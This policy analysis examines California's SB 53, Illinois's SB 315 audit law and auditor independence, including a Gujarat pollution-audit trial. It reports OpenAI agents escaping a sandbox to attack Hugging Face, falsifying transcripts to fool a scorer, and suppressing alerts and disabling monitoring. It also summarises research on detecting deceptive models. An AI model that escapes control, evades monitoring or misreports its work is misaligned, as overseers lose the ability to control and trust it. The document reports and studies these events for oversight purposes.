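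A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that arises in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

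The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company that seldom uses outside assessors could therefore probably comply by saying so. However, a developer has to follow its framework once it is public. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

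The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is basic information such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Most already publish a "system card" with each model, and this can serve as the report under the act.

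Only a release triggers this duty. The main model in the July incident needed no transparency report, because OpenAI had not released it.

Developers may black out trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The five-year rule is the act's only rule about keeping records, so the act doesn't require developers to keep logs or transcripts like those that METR and Redwood Research relied on.

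### What the state receives in confidence

Developers send other reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. They use a confidential portal that also accepts incident reports from the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the emergency office.

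Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are the only regular reports under the act that cover models before release, and the public does not see them.

Californians can normally request documents that state agencies hold, but the act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports. From 2027 the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing only anonymised, combined information about incidents. These totals will be hard to use because so few companies are large enough to qualify. For example, a reader might learn that the office reviewed four incidents in a year without learning which company had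 three of them.

An earlier draft of the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final version sends them to an office that must review them and may pass them on to other state agencies, but the act gives that office no power to demand further documents or inspect a company. Only the attorney general, who might not see the reports, can sue for penalties.

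A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or as a separate violation each day.

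### The case for relying on developers

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as building on the "trust, but verify" approach that a working group convened by the governor had recommended. There are good reasons for relying partly on trust.

The act gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. In 2024, a developer that ignored its own safety framework could expect criticism and perhaps a difficult case under consumer law. The attorney general can now seek a penalty for the breach without showing that it hurt anyone. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, so a false reassurance in an interview could count. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

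Confidentiality is also useful because an honest incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it could help attackers. A company that expects its report to become public also has a reason to let its lawyers write it, and they will probably leave out useful details.

The law also adds little burden, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted. Methods for testing dangerous abilities change quickly, so a test written into law in 2025 could have been useless by the time the act took effect. Developers know more than the state about their own models, so it makes some sense to have them propose the tests and then hold them to what they proposed.

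The ban on false statements seems to me the strongest of these arguments, but someone has to discover that a statement is false. That usually requires a record that contradicts it, and the developer has the records. The act addresses this problem mainly by protecting employees who might reveal those records.

A frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the claim. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing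 evidence" to prove that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

The act's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a false claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act also doesn't protect staff who talk to journalists. Still, employees' reports are the only information the attorney general receives under the act that the company hasn't chosen and worded itself.

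### How good are the self-reports?

The main objections to the act are that developers choose what to measure and that nobody has to check the results. Research on voluntary disclosure gives some reason to worry about both, though it mostly predates the law.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their main models. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so part of the drop may reflect stricter scoring. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people began using the models. SB 53 will do little about these gaps, because the transparency reports it requires do not have to cover any of them. Because the index measures how much a company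 discloses, a company could score well with a detailed but inaccurate account.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had excellent security and published nothing about it, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. SB 53 should help somewhat, because large developers must now describe in their frameworks how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

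According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the change and a justification. The law may even encourage it, because weakening a promise reduces what a developer can be fined for. The finding does not show that the law had this effect, and companies also had competitive reasons to drop such promises.

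### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required for such a model. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

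OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that autonomy. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

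OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had used substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one lacked the ability. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

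The dispute offers evidence both for and against relying on self-reports. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report, and the accusation had legal weight only because of SB 53. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results. An outsider could compare the two documents and point out a mismatch, but could not settle whether the model had long-range autonomy without testing it independently or seeing OpenAI's full results. The act gives no outsider the right to do either.

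The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI if its reading of the framework were wrong. The exception covers misleading statements, but failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the law's text provides no such exception for it. A court would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model.

No court has had the chance to rule on the alleged breach. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan, provided it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

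### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face probably did not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The act recognises four kinds, and three of them require actual harm. Two require death or bodily injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after a developer loses control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The attack had no known consequences of these kinds.

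The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of the developer, and some agents had falsified their transcripts. OpenAI could reply that these were small experiments meant to fool an automated scorer, and that they did not show an increased risk of catastrophe. It might well win that argument. But the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and if it doesn't report the incident, the emergency office may never learn that there was a question.

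The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also cites Politico's reporting that the incident fell outside the law's existing disclosure rules. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It may also have voluntarily filed a report with California, but the public cannot check because such reports are confidential.

The deadline made little difference in this case, because OpenAI announced its role a day after it connected the attack to its own tests. The warnings its staff received between May and early July mattered more. None involved death or injury, so the state would probably not have heard about them even if OpenAI had fully complied with the act.

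On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation, The Next Web reports. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents that take over the developer's own servers. OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules to stop models from circumventing internal security. The legislative session was nearly over, and Politico said it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

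OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and to duties to prevent incidents of this kind. Wiener still considers SB 53 a strong law, though he told KQED that the work was not finished.

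New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Having three days instead of 15 would matter a great deal if an attack were still under way, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that a developer fails to notice or decides are not reportable. Of the three states, only Illinois has mandated an outside audit, in SB 315.

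### Enforcement through other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been preparing to police AI companies for months before he sued OpenAI on 16 November. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

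The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is right, it is the best evidence so far of how little SB 53's definition of an incident covers. California has a reporting law, but it learned of these events through an investigation, after one of them had become international news.

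The complaint alleges that even then OpenAI answered the subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

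The suit's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition, so violations of SB 53 could become part of the case. SB 53 by itself provides only for fines, but the older laws allow the court order Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. No developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53 so far.

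Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That episode comes closer to SB 53's definition of deception than the Hugging Face attack, since the agents appear to have been doing ordinary work rather than taking a test. Whether OpenAI also reported it to the emergency office is confidential too.

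In November four private groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, tried a similar route by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order. It quotes at length the companies' warnings about their own technology, including a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose such risks to investors, but their lawyers may now advise them to write less where disclosure is voluntary.

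## Illinois's SB 315: a yearly audit of frontier developers

Illinois borrowed most of California's SB 53 and added an outside audit, which the California law lacks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) lists Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York. It is the first to require them to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit of their compliance.

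The duty applies to large frontier developers, which the act defines by the same thresholds of computing power and revenue as SB 53. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or later.

### What the auditor has to check

The audit covers only Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The duties in that section closely follow California's: developers must publish a framework, issue transparency reports, summarize the risks from internal use, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents are in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer failed to report one.

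The ban on false statements may prove the most useful item on the list. In California, outsiders seldom have the records that would expose a false claim, but an Illinois auditor can ask for them. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could compare the full test results with what the company told the public.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. As in California, a company with a modest plan will pass if it carries the plan out. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", which the act does not define. It must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to put the framework into practice. Finally, it must describe its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any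 conflicts of interest.

An unfavorable audit cannot stop a release either. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for much stronger rules, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed, much as it grounds unsafe aircraft.

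### What the auditor and the state may see

Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever they have published under the act. That plainly covers documents and probably logs and transcripts. The act does not mention interviews with staff or permission to run the model, so a developer could argue that it does not have to grant either.

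A developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits could seriously weaken the audit. The three people who reviewed the Hugging Face incident had far too many transcripts to read, so an AI model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for them. An auditor who could not copy the files would need the developer's permission, and probably its computers, to use a model in this way. The auditor might also leave without working papers, so if someone later suspected that the audit had missed something, the evidence would be with the developer. The act requires the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but it has no such rule for the evidence behind the report.

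The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in California. Officials can ask to see the report, but the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Yet it also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the state might obtain one. The attorney general could seek the full report through discovery in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

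Under the framework that Anthropic released alongside Amodei's essay, outside evaluators would publish their own review and comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Illinois could adopt this without revealing trade secrets, and readers would at least learn whether someone independent thought the redacted passages mattered.

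The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its ownership and contacts, or for failing to correct false information in it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit and safety duties, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations, so an auditor's account of a material deviation could give the attorney general grounds to sue. A thorough audit of a whole company could cost more than the first fine for not having one. In the Hugging Face review, which concentrated on a single week, OpenAI's models alone did analysis worth about $400,000. A developer would still have reasons to comply, since anyone could notice that it had published no report.

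### Who may call themselves an auditor

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed professional rules, but AI safety has no comparable rules.

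The act does not specify who decides whether an auditor is competent. It does not create a licence, assign anyone to write the missing standards, or set a penalty for careless work. In practice the developer will decide when it chooses an auditor, at least until the attorney general challenges a choice. The developer may also replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The ban on financial interests may not cover an auditor that earns most of its income from one client's fees. Researchers tested this kind of dependence in a randomised trial with factory auditors in Gujarat.

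On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria, by 1 January 2028, for recognising "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and choosing the methods for doing so. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. Developers have one modest reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant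 but not conclusive evidence.

The July version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have created a seven-member commission to write two standards for AI systems themselves, a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced one for safety beyond that. The final law omits the commission and both standards. The agency will look at existing standards when it decides which auditors to recognise, but it does not have to decide how safe a model should be.

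The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. Applicants list their certifications, the laws they audit under and the standards they use. The register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors.

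The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has better rules on independence than Illinois's SB 315. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who held a material role in the audited activity at the client within the past 12 months. No individual may seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client, but under the final text they can start negotiating for a job the day after they finish.

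AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years and to list in their reports any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Both requirements would have been valuable in Illinois. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

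Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open, and its act does not refer to California's criteria. A developer could still cite an auditor's status in California as evidence of the auditor's competence. Virginia may add another scheme. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that legislators there have asked a state commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for audits and helped with the Illinois and California bills.

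A California bill proposed on 7 December 2026 would go considerably further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), or AB 1, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. The bill would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, and would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's emergency office, which now cannot demand documents, could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The bill is still at the start of the legislative process.

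According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it passed in 2027, it could well suspend the Illinois audit before anyone had carried one out. The Illinois act does allow developers to comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, provided that law also requires independent audits.

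### Four levels of assurance

An auditor could satisfy the Illinois act by reading the company's documents and accepting its explanations, or could do much more work and test those explanations against raw logs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust, so readers can place more confidence in the conclusion.

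AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 the auditor would assume even less and examine the company's systems, processes and risks more fully. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, and recommend research and pilot projects to make them feasible.

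METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong at AAL-1 on this scale. Anthropic writes an account of the risks its models pose, and METR assesses the argument. Such a review can expose weak reasoning or missing evidence, but Anthropic decides what goes into the report. Anthropic's proposed framework would make these reviews compulsory for developers of advanced AI. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and ask the company questions. It would then publish its view of the report's rigour and of any claims it disagreed with.

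The Hugging Face review is harder to assign to a level. The reviewers tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts, which is the sort of independence AAL-2 requires, but their scope was narrow, and AAL-2 requires a view of the whole company. By contrast, the Illinois audit covers internal controls across the company, but the act doesn't stop the auditor from accepting the company's account of them without checking it. A simple amendment could require the auditor to state which level it had reached.

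Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or might want to, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the practical difficulties better than most, and they would benefit from a law that created demand for their services. Some of the paper's recommendations, such as waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, would constrain these organisations.

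### How much access an audit needs

For years, researchers argued mainly about black-box access, which lets auditors see only a model's outputs. Some considered it the necessary minimum, while others, including Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, argued that it was insufficient for a rigorous audit. An experiment with a model that had a hidden objective supported the second view. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

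In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho noted in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that, besides getting more access, an auditor can gain from asking the model more questions or using more computing power to analyse the answers. If extra questions could make up for a lack of access, a company that wants to protect its secrets might offer those instead.

They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied three resources: how much of the target model's internals the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, which stood in for computing power. They measured the probe's accuracy at every combination and drew contours through the combinations that gave equal accuracy. Where a contour connects high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. The contours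 describe only the probes they tested, so a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources.

In their first experiment, the probe had to estimate how unfairly a model treated two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and defined the fairness gap as the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and a denotes the group. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model gives lower scores to applicants from one district mostly needs to send it enough applications.

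Goyal and her co-authors then tested the probe against a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the answer was wrong but looked plausible. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

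The third experiment used four large language models with open weights, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probe was used to detect lies in transcripts where the model had been given a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with the full set of transcripts and one layer. The benefit varied considerably between models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

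The probes scored much lower on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the scores worse, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of one sort of lie. An auditor will not usually know in advance what sort of deception to look for, so these lower scores better indicate what access would achieve in practice.

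The classifiers in the first two experiments had only five inputs each, and the contour charts show the best of 64 runs, which makes every combination look better than it typically performs. The exact numbers will not transfer to a frontier model. The result about the dishonest developer matters most for a law like SB 315, even though the deception in that experiment was designed to be hard to detect from outputs. An auditor who suspects the developer of giving misleading answers may gain nothing from more queries. But if the developer is honest and the audit concerns outputs, a large number of queries could be a reasonable substitute for access to the model's internals.

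To find out whether a company followed its own framework, an Illinois auditor needs emails, test records and people who will answer questions. Most of the audit will not involve querying the model or examining its hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues note that others could extend their method to documentation and logs, but they did not test it on either.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. Bennett argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging an auditor's quality, so a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Supporters accept much of this premise. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists quickly increasing the number of auditors without losing quality among the most urgent problems. It recommends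 an accreditation scheme, and suggests that organisations could form consortia or subcontract where none has all the necessary expertise.

The shortage of auditors is a better argument against requiring audits of every AI system than against SB 315, which applies only to the small group of companies that exceed both its thresholds. A few competent teams could audit them all. But if only a few organisations can do the work and only a few companies can hire them, both sides have a reason to avoid offending each other. METR's reviewers acknowledged a similar concern in their report on OpenAI, although they had taken no fee.

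According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade body, objected to California creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Its support may not be altruistic, since a company that expects audits has good reason to prefer one federal audit to several state ones.

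Developers also worry that an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or, worse, details that would help someone steal a model. Supporters reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Illinois addressed the concern by letting developers control how auditors handle materials, and it probably went too far. The risk of leaks justifies making auditors read the most sensitive files on site, but it does not justify giving the attorney general only the version that the company has redacted.

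An audit can also become the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and his co-authors worry about. SB 315 is vulnerable to this because the auditor measures the developer against promises that the developer wrote. Vague promises are easier to keep, so the prospect of an audit gives developers another reason to write them. The Transparency Coalition expects auditors to protect their reputations, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those books. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors of public companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Illinois has no such body, and California's agency can remove bad auditors from its register but will depend largely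 on complaints to find them.

Finally, models change much faster than once a year. The same paper accepts that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that they expire automatically when the underlying facts change, with automated monitoring between audits and a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. SB 315 includes none of this. The problem is less severe for Illinois than for a safety test of a single model, because a company's internal controls and management change more slowly than its products. But an auditor who visited OpenAI in spring 2026 would have left before the alerts of late June and early July, and the next visit would have come long after the attack on Hugging Face.

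The evaluators in Bauer-Kahan's bill would be on site when such an alert came in, but they might also grow close to the people they worked beside every day. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access and a larger number of more independent outsiders. Having the state assign the evaluators would at least prevent a developer from picking the ones it liked.

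## A randomised trial in Gujarat: auditors whom the audited firm neither chooses nor pays

Under Illinois's SB 315, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The first of these audits is more than a year away, so there are no results to study, but four economists have measured how the same arrangement affected pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The trial matters for AI audits because it is a controlled test of auditor independence. In every audit market the economists knew of when they published it, the audited party hired its own auditor.

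### The ordinary system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the smaller factories hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited three times a year, for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

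The system had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Auditors worked in teams of four, needed relevant degrees, and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. California's new laws on AI auditors rely on similar tools, mainly official recognition, a register and the threat of removal.

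In Gujarat these safeguards achieved little. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that admitted paying anything for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Textile plants were by far the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator assumed that the figures were wrong and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator was ignoring the reports, but they lost.

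### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary system for 2009 and 2010.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one or dismiss one who found too much. They paid the auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees per plant regardless of the findings, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.

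A second team, from engineering colleges that never audited plants of this type, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, measured by how far an auditor's readings differed from the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

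Towards the end of that year, the colleges also made repeat checks at a sample of plants in the control group. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The repeat checks found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently wrote down figures that would pass without attracting attention, which was cheaper than measuring, even when an accurate reading would have made the plant look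 better.

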